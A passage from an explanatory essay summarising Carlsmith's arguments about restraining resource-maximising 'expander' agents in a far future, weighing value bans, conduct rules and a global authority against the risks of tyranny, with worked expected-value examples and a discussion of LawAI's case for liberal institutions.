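Such a border might not last. The expander would put its whole share into growth while the altruist spent part of hers on happy people, so it would outgrow her and could not be trusted to keep their earlier agreement. Once it had used up most of its own territory, it would have even more reason to want hers. She could rely on the agreement if defence took few resources, or if other agents helped to enforce it. Paperclip makers and dynasty-builders would have reason to help, since the expander might try to take their territory next.

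### Stopping some rivals from arising

If some agents will not bargain or cannot be trusted to keep a bargain, the alternative is to stop them from arising or growing. Carlsmith considers a ban on creating such agents, and enforced limits on space settlement, reproduction, technology or military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

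A ban on certain values would be hard to enforce fairly, because a pure expander and a patient altruist behave much the same while gathering resources. Inspectors would have to examine motives. Suppose one in 1,000 new agents is a pure expander, and a test catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly condemns 1 per cent of the rest. Among a million new agents, it would catch 990 expanders, condemn 9,990 innocent agents and miss 10 expanders. Those 10 could copy themselves and grow, which might be enough to defeat the purpose of the ban.

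Rules about conduct avoid some of this difficulty. The fishers of Alanya needed to know only where a man had put his boat, not why he wanted more fish. Similarly, a rule that every space probe must carry jointly approved instructions could restrain an expander without anyone identifying it. But an authority able to stop every unapproved launch would have enormous power, and it would have to keep that power for as long as anyone could build a probe.

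Carlsmith worries that people who call for such control imagine their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. It could become totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stagnant, like a monopoly that shuts out newcomers. It could also impose one culture on everyone and end experiment and learning. Even a well-meaning authority would face internal conflicts and changes in its own values. Assadi also warns that stopping competition from eroding values may be intractable, and that trying may increase other risks.

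Whether a global authority is worth having depends on how likely each danger is. Suppose a good future is worth 100, and without control there is a 20 per cent chance that expanders take over and leave nothing of value, so the expected value is 80. A global authority would cut that chance to 2 per cent, but might turn into a lasting tyranny worth only 10. It is worth having if the chance of tyranny is below 20 per cent. If the original danger from expanders is only 5 per cent, the chance of tyranny has to be below about 3 per cent.

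A central authority can make mistakes, which is another reason to limit its control. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that liberal institutions succeed because they keep discovering better futures that nobody could have planned. Its example is that nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen coal miners giving way to ultrasound technicians. An authority that fixed the permitted ways of life would prevent such discoveries. LawAI expects liberal institutions to remain valuable into the far future, including during large-scale space settlement. But these institutions have so far governed people who mostly want to use what they own, and we have no experience of how the institutions would cope with a citizen who wanted to burn it all.

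Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial control over competition, at least where pure expanders are involved, despite the dangers. When a listener remarked that this sounded much like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he agreed that the task is to find the right mix of control from above and freedom from below.
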